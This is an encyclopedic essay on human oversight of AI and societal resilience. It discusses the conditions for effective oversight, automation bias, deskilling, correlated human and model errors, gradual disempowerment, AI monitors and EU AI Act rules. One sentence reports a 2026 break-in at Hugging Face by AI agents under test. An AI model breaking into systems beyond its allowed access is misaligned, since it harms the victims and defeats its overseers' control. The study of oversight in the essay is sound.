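# Human oversight as a condition of resilience in societies that rely on AI

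## What human oversight and resilience mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can question, correct, override or stop it. Hospitals, employers and governments now use such systems to sort, rank and recommend, and some laws require human oversight where a mistake could do serious harm. A broader claim is that a society that relies on AI stays resilient only if enough people can still notice that something is wrong, judge it for themselves and act. The control room of an electricity grid can illustrate the terms this claim depends on.

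Grid operators keep supply equal to demand by telling power stations to produce more or less, which the industry calls dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes how machine-learning systems can give operators real-time recommendations so that they decide faster in critical moments. Suppose an AI system issues the dispatch instructions itself, and an operator on duty supervises it. Most of what she knows about the grid is AI-mediated, meaning that an AI system has selected, summarised or ranked it before it reaches her. She performs an override when she cancels an instruction and issues her own. If the system goes down, her crew's fallback is to run the grid by telephone, using a procedure they have rehearsed. Her unaided performance is how well she could do the dispatch without the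 AI system.

An operator may follow a bad recommendation even though a meter on the wall contradicts it, or miss a fault because the system did not detect it. Psychologists call both errors automation bias. Oversight can also fail through what engineers call a common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once because they all depend on the same thing. For example, if the system and the operator's own screen both rely on the same broken sensor, she can check the system's output against her screen, find that they agree, and still be wrong.

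### Forms of oversight

The operator's job could take at least three forms. In the first, called "human in the loop", the system proposes each instruction and waits for her approval. In the second, "human on the loop", the system acts on its own while she watches and steps in when she sees a reason to. In the third, she sets the limits in advance (how far the system may change a station's output, how much reserve it must hold, when it must hand back control) and leaves individual decisions to the system. "Human in command" usually means something like this third form, together with the power to decide whether to use the system at all.

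These arrangements require different things of the same person. Approval requires her to review every decision, but if decisions arrive every few minutes and are nearly always right, she may start approving them without checking. Monitoring requires her to notice problems without being prompted. Limits don't need her constant attention, but how well they work depends on how well their author anticipated problems.

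In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) regard all three models as partial. They point out that most people encounter AI through recommendation systems and social media feeds, where nobody is appointed to oversee it. They want education to make oversight a widespread ability, so that people in many roles can tell when a system has gone beyond reasonable bounds. Their proposal is theoretical, and work on measuring this ability is still under way. It also stretches the meaning of "oversight", because a person scrolling through a feed can doubt what it shows and close it but can't correct or stop the system that ranks it.

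### What effective oversight requires

Having a person oversee an AI system doesn't guarantee that the system will be safer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and concludes that a person's oversight is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

A human overseer needs causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, which is sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of her situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are open to her and what each would bring about. She needs self-control, meaning that she can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it through. Drugs, lack of sleep or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues give the example of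 someone whose job overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She also needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. If a racist oversees a university admissions system and overturns the high rankings of applicants of colour, the oversight is worthless even if that person has full power, knowledge and self-control.

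On this account the first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome, so effective oversight comes to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. That has a practical consequence. An employer can't make a worker answerable for an AI system's mistakes just by giving her the title of overseer, if her stop button does nothing or nobody has explained the system to her. (The group warns against reading this as a statement about legal liability, which varies from one legal system to another.)

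"Sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions mean different things in a factory and a courtroom, and Sterz and colleagues say they left these terms in the definition vague on purpose. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't try to settle how much is enough. So the four conditions work better as a checklist for finding problems, including ones that are easy to miss, than as a measure of effectiveness. For instance, requiring a written report for every override may lead people to let doubtful outputs through, even though the rule seems to improve accountability.

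Epistemic access and causal power are the two conditions that matter most for the larger claim about society. People need epistemic access to recognise danger and causal power to act on it, and a person can have one without the other.

In the blackout of 14 August 2003, which left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had the means to intervene but lacked the information they needed. A control-room alarm had stopped working, and they didn't know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service after touching trees. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, they took no action that might have contained the outage. The investigators' final report concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the outage by disconnecting a piece of its system in the Cleveland area, as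 reported in the newspaper's *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

A FirstEnergy operator had noticed part of the problem. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* records that he was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and asked for more voltage support. The task force put "inadequate situational awareness" at the company in its first group of causes, partly because FirstEnergy did not use an effective method for working out what the next equipment failure would do to the grid. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body then responsible for North American grid reliability, objected to blaming the alarm at all and attributed the blackout to what people and organisations had decided, done and failed to do. The software was conventional, but with AI there is the same gap between being able to act and knowing that one should.

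An overseer can also know about a problem but lack the power to fix it. Sterz and colleagues describe the "mere observer", who can only watch as the harm unfolds, and the person with "pseudo-options", who seems to have a choice but cannot change anything, because the stop button is broken or because the organisation ignores her actions by default. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) applies the same point to institutions, arguing that detecting a problem has limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system.

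The two conditions may also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than participants who had one. The finding concerns what people felt they knew, which may differ from what they did know. Still, it suggests that giving overseers a token role is risky, because people who believe they can't change the outcome may also come to feel that they don't understand it.

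### From one overseer to a resilient society

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri et al., 2026) traces the academic concept of resilience to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who in 1973 asked whether a system can absorb change and keep the relationships between its parts through repeated unexpected events. A forest that burns and grows back with much the same web of species is resilient in this sense, even if it looks ruined for years. Social scientists later applied the idea to human communities and expanded it to include how people cope with a disruption, change their habits because of what they learned from it, and sometimes rebuild their institutions so that more of them can get the resources they need in the next crisis.

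Societal resilience is a society's capacity to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt so that later shocks do less harm. In a blackout, a hospital absorbs the shock by running on its own generators, and the grid recovers as crews bring power stations back one by one. Adaptation is slower and more political. For example, the final report on the 2003 blackout made 46 recommendations, and the first was to replace the industry's voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules.

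Simons and colleagues use a framework that distinguishes vulnerability (the background conditions that expose a society to a risk), coping capacity (what it can do in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (what it changes over the longer term). A company that builds AI into critical infrastructure adds to vulnerability because its customers come to depend on the product, but it can also add to coping capacity by providing monitoring tools that show users when a failure requires them to step in. Simons and colleagues stress that resilience is always to a particular risk, so a country that handles floods well may have no plan for a faulty AI system in its hospitals.

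They also record an objection to the word "resilience", which can make a technology sound inevitable and shift the burden onto the people it affects, who then have to "adjust" to risks that somebody else created. The objection seems fair as an argument against using resilience in place of safer systems, but it doesn't weaken the case for being ready when a system fails anyway.

Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher and a founder of resilience engineering, divides resilience into four abilities an organisation needs: responding (knowing what to do), monitoring (knowing what to look for), learning from what has happened, and anticipating what may come. Most discussion of human oversight concerns monitoring and responding, because the operator in the control room watches and intervenes. She can do little by herself to help the organisation learn or anticipate. The organisation can learn from her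 correct overrides only if someone collects them and asks why she made them.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by placing resilience at three levels. Psychological resilience is a person's ability to keep working towards her goal under stress and her willingness to revise her approach. Social resilience means that she has trusted people who can help and correct her. Organisational resilience is the institution's ability to learn from anomalies and restore its work. Each level supports the one before it, because a worker copes better with good colleagues around her, and colleagues can do more when the organisation permits them to raise problems and gives them a procedure for it. A team may look well coordinated but be fragile if every hard case ends up with the same specialist.

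The evidence Liu and colleagues gather for these levels comes mostly from outside AI. One study followed 109 adults through 15 days of a strict COVID-19 lockdown in Colombia and found less distress on days when people felt more connected to others. Another, of 51 manufacturing teams, found more learning behaviour in teams whose members felt safe to speak up. Both studies make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how people cope when an automated system causes the disruption. Liu and colleagues say that direct studies of AI have so far mainly measured task performance and reliance on advice, which are not the same as resilience.

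### The ironies of automation

Human oversight depends on the person who steps in still being able to do the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation itself tends to erode that ability. She was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but people who study AI still start from her argument.

A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much of the work as possible, which removes the easy, frequent tasks. The operator is left with the rare, hard tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

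But the operator got her practice by doing the easy part. Experienced operators change the state of a plant with few actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level; with inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, and so does knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore be a beginner again when she has to take over. By then something has already gone wrong, the usual actions may not work, and she needs more skill than on an ordinary day. This loss is called deskilling, a term that also covers people who never acquire the skill because a machine always did the work. Bainbridge also foresaw this, writing that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Studies that follow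 people over time can test whether such losses are measurable.

Even an operator who has kept her skills would start at a disadvantage when responding to an alarm. Under manual control, operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, so if she must act at once, she has very little information to act on.

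Monitoring an automated system is difficult. Research on vigilance going back to 1950 has shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails, and nobody at FirstEnergy did so in time in 2003. Making operators write a log doesn't solve it either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

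Bainbridge argues that when companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, a person can't check in real time whether it is deciding correctly. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve it. This argument is stronger for AI systems that people adopt because they outperform experts.

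She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant shouldn't exist. Where people still had to take over, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or else practice on a simulator. She did not conclude that plants should go back to manual control. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest spending on training. In the paper, she reasons from other people's studies, many of them small and set in industrial plants or cockpits, and reports no experiment of her own. Each step of her argument needs testing where AI is now used.

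### The out-of-the-loop problem

Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the slower and poorer response of people who must take over a task they have only been watching. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reviewed decades of work on it, much of it her own. She traces accidents of this kind to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's current grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. She gives three causes: displays that show too little, complacency and lapses of vigilance, and the mental disengagement of a person who no longer makes the decisions. The problem differs from deskilling, because even a pilot with excellent skills can be out of the loop if she hasn't been following the flight. One review that Endsley cites counted 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding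 what the automation was doing, and she considers the 2003 blackout a similar case.

People are also poor judges of whether they are in the loop. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed the Autopilot driver-assistance system improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Operators who don't realize they have lost awareness have no reason to pay closer attention.

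Endsley also describes difficulties specific to AI. Systems that learn from data don't follow rules that a user can inspect, and they may change after the user has got used to them. Their advice also influences the judgement of the person who is supposed to check it, because people tend to start from the recommendation and then look for information that confirms or refutes it.

One response is to automate less than is possible. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer, on the idea that intermediate levels of automation keep the operator involved. However, there is pressure to automate more. Endsley's "automation conundrum" states that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information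 and able to take over. Some of her examples of what AI does badly come from the first months of ChatGPT and are outdated, but the conundrum does not depend on them, since it implies that better AI makes takeover harder.

The conundrum describes how people perform when a system fails, not how often it fails, so more automation does not necessarily mean more harm. A dispatch system that fails once in ten years, and whose operators take over clumsily when it does, may do less damage than skilled operators who make small mistakes every week. It may also do more, if the one failure is large enough.

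## The argument for keeping people able to step in, and the case against it

The case for preserving people's ability to step in rests on five premises:

1. AI systems fail, come under attack or become unavailable in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. When many organisations rely on a few providers, these failures coincide.
3. A person is a useful second check only if her errors are independent of the machine's.
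4. Expertise that a society has lost is slow to rebuild.
5. Markets pay too little for spare capacity.

If the premises all hold, someone must deliberately maintain human skill, starting before anyone needs it. Some of the premises have much more support than others. They also leave open whether the backup must be a person, since a second machine of a different kind might work.

### Failures that coincide

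The easiest premise to support is that AI systems can fail in unforeseen ways. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses several 2026 incidents, including a breach of an Australian government health portal and a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that a system has to perform reliably where little is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Such trials catch many faults, but mostly those that appear under ordinary conditions, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Trials also can't show whether the supplier will still be available next year. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary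 Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they mention that the US government designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. A customer who has to drop a working product for such a reason needs a fallback as much as one whose product has crashed.

Whether failures coincide depends on the kind of failure. If a thousand hospitals use the same model and an attacker finds a flaw in it, all of them are exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s. An outage of the shared model would also affect all the hospitals at once.

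Errors of judgement are less clear-cut. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the standard result, which Kleinberg and Raghavan published in 2021. Each decision-maker may do best by adopting the same scoring rule as everyone else, yet together they can end up worse off than if they had relied on noisier evaluators who err independently. Buying from different suppliers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The three companies that built these models trained them on much the same internet text and refined them by similar methods.

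That figure probably overstates the dependence. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither influenced the other. How much "monoculture" a researcher finds therefore depends on how she defines independence. But the explanation hardly matters to somebody planning a fallback, because if both systems fail on the same hard cases, the second is no backup for those cases.

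### The reviewer as a second check

Suppose an AI system that looks for tumours on scans misses 1 in every 100, and a reviewer examines the same scans. If she catches 80% of the tumours the system misses, 0.2% of all tumours go undetected (1% × 20%), or 200 out of 100,000. If she relies on the system and catches only 10% of its misses, 0.9% go undetected, or 900 out of 100,000.

An employer could easily prefer the wrong reviewer. Suppose an independent reviewer finds 80% of tumours, whether or not the system has flagged them, while another reviewer agrees with the system whenever the system is right. If the employer scores them on their own answers, the independent reviewer gets 80% and the dependent one gets 99.1%, nearly all of it from agreeing with the system.

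Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, gave the general formula in a study of breast-cancer screening:

```
P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses) + covariance
```

The covariance measures how much the two tend to fail on the same cases. If their failures are independent, it is zero and the formula gives the example's 0.2% (0.01 × 0.20).

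Keeping the person and the machine apart doesn't make the covariance zero. Suppose that 5% of tumours are hard to see, and that the machine misses a fifth of those and none of the others, or 1% of all tumours. The reviewer misses 60% of the hard ones and about 18% of the rest, or 20% overall. Both miss the same 0.6% of tumours, three times what we would expect if their misses were independent, even though neither has seen the other's work. Strigini and colleagues point out that the covariance can also be negative. A tool that was especially good at finding the cancers people overlook could be very useful, even if it was much worse than people at finding most others.

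Engineers learned not to assume that failures are independent long before hospitals used AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. This also seems to be true of mammograms, since the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

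Amoei and colleagues want each hospital, before it adopts a model, to have unaided clinicians and the model diagnose the same cases and to count how many both get wrong. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest that a hospital might refuse a model if the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors.

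This test is sensible but needs many cases. At these error rates, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published such a count from a hospital's own cases. The 80% in the tumour example is therefore an assumption, and anyone who uses the calculation to defend human oversight has to show that real reviewers come near it. Researchers have documented automation bias in many settings, which is a reason to doubt that reviewers do.

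A person and a model can also lose whatever independence they had when one sees the other's answer. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, when the model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. So a model's answer can be swayed by the person's, as well as the reverse, and agreement between them may be very weak evidence that they are right. This is why Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's answer.

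### One model at many sites

Suppose that 100 hospitals each see a patient with the same rare infection. If every hospital uses a different system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of missing the infection, then on average one hospital misses it and the others can warn that hospital. If all 100 use the same system, the average is still one, but 99 times out of 100 no hospital misses the infection, and one time in 100 they all do. A region can cope with one hospital's mistake by sending help from the others, but it can't do that when every hospital makes the same mistake.

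Reviewers matter most in that last case. If each catches 80% of the system's misses, about 80 of the 100 hospitals raise the alarm. If each catches only 10%, about 10 do, which may still be enough to warn the rest. At that 10% rate, the chance that no reviewer notices anything is about 1 in 38,000 with 100 hospitals, but 35% with 10. So mediocre reviewers can still protect a large network, provided that they tell each other what they find and don't all fail for the same reason. A hundred reviewers are little better than one if they all read an AI-written summary that leaves out the same symptom.

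People's errors aren't automatically independent of each other's, with or without AI. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, combined participants' answers into committees that decided by majority vote. Without AI, participants were right 67.8% of the time on average and the committees 70.5%, but the committees would have reached 75.6% if the errors had been independent. When participants had AI help during the task, they made fewer errors, and the remaining errors were more varied, which is evidence that a shared tool doesn't always make people err alike. However, this result only compares people's errors with each other, and people who check an AI also need to make different errors from the AI.

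### Skills that nobody pays to keep

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observe that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while each human expert takes years to train. People may also stop training for a job long before AI is good enough to do it. A student who expects machines to read scans in ten years has little reason to become a radiologist, and a hospital has little reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It reinforces itself, because the resulting shortage of experts makes the switch to AI more necessary.

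The argument for keeping people able to step in is strong for surgery and power grid operation, but weak for work that a newcomer can learn in two weeks. It is also weaker where another supplier can replace a failed system within hours, provided the replacement doesn't have the same fault.

The economic premise is a standard argument about public goods. A hospital that employs two more radiologists than it needs pays their full salaries every year. If a shared model fails, neighbouring hospitals also benefit from the extra radiologists without having paid for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Simons and colleagues summarise it, argues that the benefits of resilience in general are so spread out that each party invests too little in it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect private firms to underinvest in AI literacy and workforce training for this reason.

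Firms do pay for human checks when they would bear the damage themselves. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times. The premise applies to harm that a firm can pass on to others, and to rare failures that no single firm expects to face. Proposals such as RAND's for a reserve of workers are meant to cover those cases.

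Governments won't necessarily do better where markets fail. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US federal government's record on resilience as underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and the veto points and procedures that have built up over decades have made all three slow.

### When institutions no longer need people

The argument so far treats people as a backup for machines, while *Gradual Disempowerment* is about people's bargaining power. People steer the economy, culture and the state through visible means such as voting and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reasons to educate them and can't antagonise them without limit. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can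 use discretion in applying a harsh rule. If AI did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and took over policing, the government would have fewer reasons to care what its citizens wanted, even if it still held elections.

The nearest existing example is the rentier state, whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Such a government can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and its citizens take less part in politics. This supports a weaker version of the argument but not the extreme one, because even an oil state needs human police and clerks.

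Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution would make up for the failure of another. If people lost their wages to AI and the state taxed the profits to support them, citizens would depend on the state for income, but the state would no longer depend on them for tax revenue. They also doubt that human oversight would survive competition, because a company that insists on strict oversight may lose to one that hands control to AI. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each did exactly what its owner asked.

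*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) connects this gradual process to sudden shocks. It describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. If people had already lost their skills and influence, few would be able to respond to such an event, and institutions would have little reason to listen to those who could.

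Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep leverage over institutions only while those institutions need their ordinary work. If that is right, keeping a reserve of trained people isn't enough. A thousand grid operators who practise on simulators could restart a grid after an AI failure, but the government wouldn't depend on them from day to day, so they would have little leverage over it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is sociologically underdeveloped. It includes feedback that makes disempowerment worse but omits feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and changes in what people think AI is for. He considers it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and cites the historian Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people may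 choose not to walk through.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that states could use AI to detect and shut down unrest. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people will resist while institutions still need them. New technologies have often met resistance, which supports Jedlička. But in every historical case the people resisting could still withhold labour that somebody needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Present evidence can't settle the matter.

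### Human agency as a safeguard and as a good in itself

People often defend human agency, the power to make and act on one's own decisions, for two reasons. The first is that agency keeps people safe, because somebody who can judge and act will catch the machine's mistakes. The second is that running one's own life and society has value even when it makes nobody safer. Kulveit and colleagues hold both views. They describe a future in which living standards don't fall but people can no longer direct the economy towards goals they have chosen, and they call this an enormous loss of human potential.

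If an AI system never failed, the safety argument would give no grounds for keeping a human reviewer, but the argument from the value of agency would be unaffected. The two arguments also differ in how many people need to be able to step in. A few hundred well-trained operators might be enough to restart a power grid, but they can't exercise self-government on behalf of everyone else.

People can value agency for its own sake and still hand some work over to AI. *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, a commentator's essay, distinguishes between handing over tasks, as people did when they began to write things down, and handing over consequential judgement. It gives the example of AES, an American power company whose AI agents cut an audit from fourteen days to one hour. Few people would miss the paperwork, but it would matter more if the auditor still signed the report and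 no longer knew how to question it. The line between a task and a judgement isn't always clear, because people often learn to judge by doing the tasks.

The safety and self-government arguments need different evidence. A study showing that reviewers reduce accuracy weakens the safety argument but doesn't show whether self-government is worth having. Likewise, the fact that people value control doesn't show that human review makes hospitals safer.

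### Objections to human review

A reviewer can make a good system worse by changing answers that were right. The tumour example left out this risk because it counted only missed dangers. Suppose an AI system is right in 99% of its decisions, and a reviewer corrects 80% of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. The combined error rate is about 2.2%, more than twice that of the system alone. The reviewer improves on the system only if she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1 in 124 correct answers. The problem also arises in practice. A meta-analysis that Amoei and colleagues cite found that clinicians working with language models did not reliably outperform the better of the two alone.

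One reply is that an override needn't be final. Amoei and colleagues would send disagreements to a second clinician who judges the case independently, so a mistaken override causes a delay but may do no other harm. Another is that some errors are much worse than others, and preventing one death may justify many needless reviews. Both replies are strongest where dangers are rare and severe. For frequent, low-stakes decisions that a system nearly always gets right, the objection seems correct, and case-by-case review is probably a mistake.

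Michael Santoro, who teaches business ethics, would rather set the rules in advance. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, he argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and prone to the same biases the system was meant to correct. He imagines a dispatch system that sends too many police to minority neighbourhoods. Officers who override it call by call correct individual dispatches but leave the training data and the definition of risk unchanged. He also imagines a system that looks for suspicious vehicles, where experienced officers can tell which white van deserves attention. If their cues are systematic enough to guide them, he says, designers should build those cues into the model.

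This is right about faults that people already understand, since correcting the same known bias thousands of times is a poor use of human attention. It is less convincing for failures that nobody foresaw, because a rule can't cover what its author didn't think of. Santoro accepts that managers must keep monitoring results and that people must decide what counts as risk, so his approach still needs experts, but at an earlier stage. It may even depend on the skill it replaces. The officers learned about white vans by watching the street, and a later generation that only supervised the system would have fewer new cues to give its designers.

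The monitor might also be a machine. Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years been "superhuman" at finding software vulnerabilities. Some, called fuzzers, feed a program many unusual inputs and check whether it crashes, at a scale no person could match. An AI monitor also doesn't get tired or bored.

But a monitor should be judged by how many of the first system's misses it catches, not by its overall accuracy. In the tumour example, an AI monitor beats the independent reviewer only if it catches more than 80% of those misses. Similar models may miss the same cases. A study that Amoei and colleagues cite compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the models' errors differed more from the physicians' than from each other's. Fuzzers avoid this problem because they work quite differently from the people who wrote the program. Designers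 might get some of the same benefit from AI, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A diverse set of AI monitors could then be better than a person at catching routine errors, but the diversity would not help if they all relied on the same cloud provider and it failed.

Speed is a harder objection to answer. The Straits Times column describes military systems that cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to minutes or seconds, which makes it doubtful how much control a person can have. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour in general to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. People can still decide how fast a system may run and when it must stop, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers that halt trading after a sharp fall. The pause gives people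 time to think, but they can use it only if they understand what has happened. Where nobody can slow the system down, Bainbridge's answer for industrial plants still applies, which is that a plant should not be built without a reliable automatic response.

A company may keep a human reviewer without giving her time or power, and still find her useful as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to absorb the force of a crash and protect the passengers. In a 2019 passage quoted by The Straits Times, Elish wrote that a person in a complex automated system may become the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions. Whether or not the company intends this, the designers and managers who could have prevented the malfunction escape scrutiny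 and have less reason to fix anything.

Elish's point is a serious objection to nominal oversight, which the conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight also rule out. The objection is weaker where the overseer has real power and preparation. The column gives the example of airline pilots, who learn how their automation can fail and are encouraged to fly by hand occasionally. It would also help if investigators traced responsibility back to design decisions, as Santoro proposes, instead of stopping at the last person to touch the controls.

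### Resilience and who pays for it

Narayanan and Kapoor want to make resilience the centre of AI policy. Experts disagree about whether AI will remain a tool, as electricity did, or become a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor see no sound way to put probabilities on this, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whoever turns out to be right. By resilience, they mean acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs.

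Their measures include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, improving AI literacy and technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems, and protecting whistleblowers. They hope people on both sides of the debate can agree on these measures. They also want more competition, including openly released models, and several regulators instead of one. They concede that these last policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously.

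They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think it is impractical to enforce because the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread. They also think it would make society more fragile because many applications would rely on the same few models. In the 2026 essay they add that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions provide little extra time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, rejects their view of AI but suggests that their policies may be right anyway, because faster progress in attack makes it more urgent to avoid slowing defence.

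Narayanan and Kapoor give human oversight a limited place in their programme. They expect people to remain in control of AI, but they don't want a person in the loop for every decision. They warn that a law that classes systems only as automated or not automated would give companies no incentive to try forms of oversight in between. Most of their measures strengthen institutions and do little directly to preserve the skills of radiologists or grid operators. Their argument supports preparing for failures more than it supports any particular form of human review.

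Another objection is that resilience shifts the burden from developers to the public. The 2026 essay presents it as an advantage that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". But somebody has to pay for schools, hospitals and small government agencies, which are among the organisations the essay describes as under-defended, to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. Simons and colleagues note that technology companies have used the language of resilience to promote their philanthropy and to oppose regulation.

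Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would burden the companies that build tools, while the people who misuse the tools cause the harm. This is more persuasive for a criminal's cyberattack than for a faulty product, where the developer did cause the harm. Their stronger reply is that defences spread across society work wherever an attack comes from, including from a model that no domestic regulator controls. That shows why hospitals need to prepare, but not that they should pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has harmed, and a government could fund backup staff and training in the same way.

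## What laws and official reports require

A law that requires human oversight shows how a government understands the problem, but not whether oversight works, because legislators can require abilities that people turn out not to have. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 specifies in unusual detail what an overseer must be able to do, but mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, so an AI system that dispatches power stations could well count as high-risk. Annex I covers products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. News feeds and general chatbots usually fall outside both lists, so the oversight rules apply much more to AI-mediated decisions than to AI-mediated information.

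In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), says the regulation took effect on 27 July and that its most consequential change was to postpone the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. The high-risk duties, including those on human oversight, now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Regulators can't enforce the duties before those dates, so there is no enforcement record to judge them by.

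### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, data governance and cybersecurity. Lawmakers therefore didn't mean the overseer to make up for a system that falls short of those requirements.

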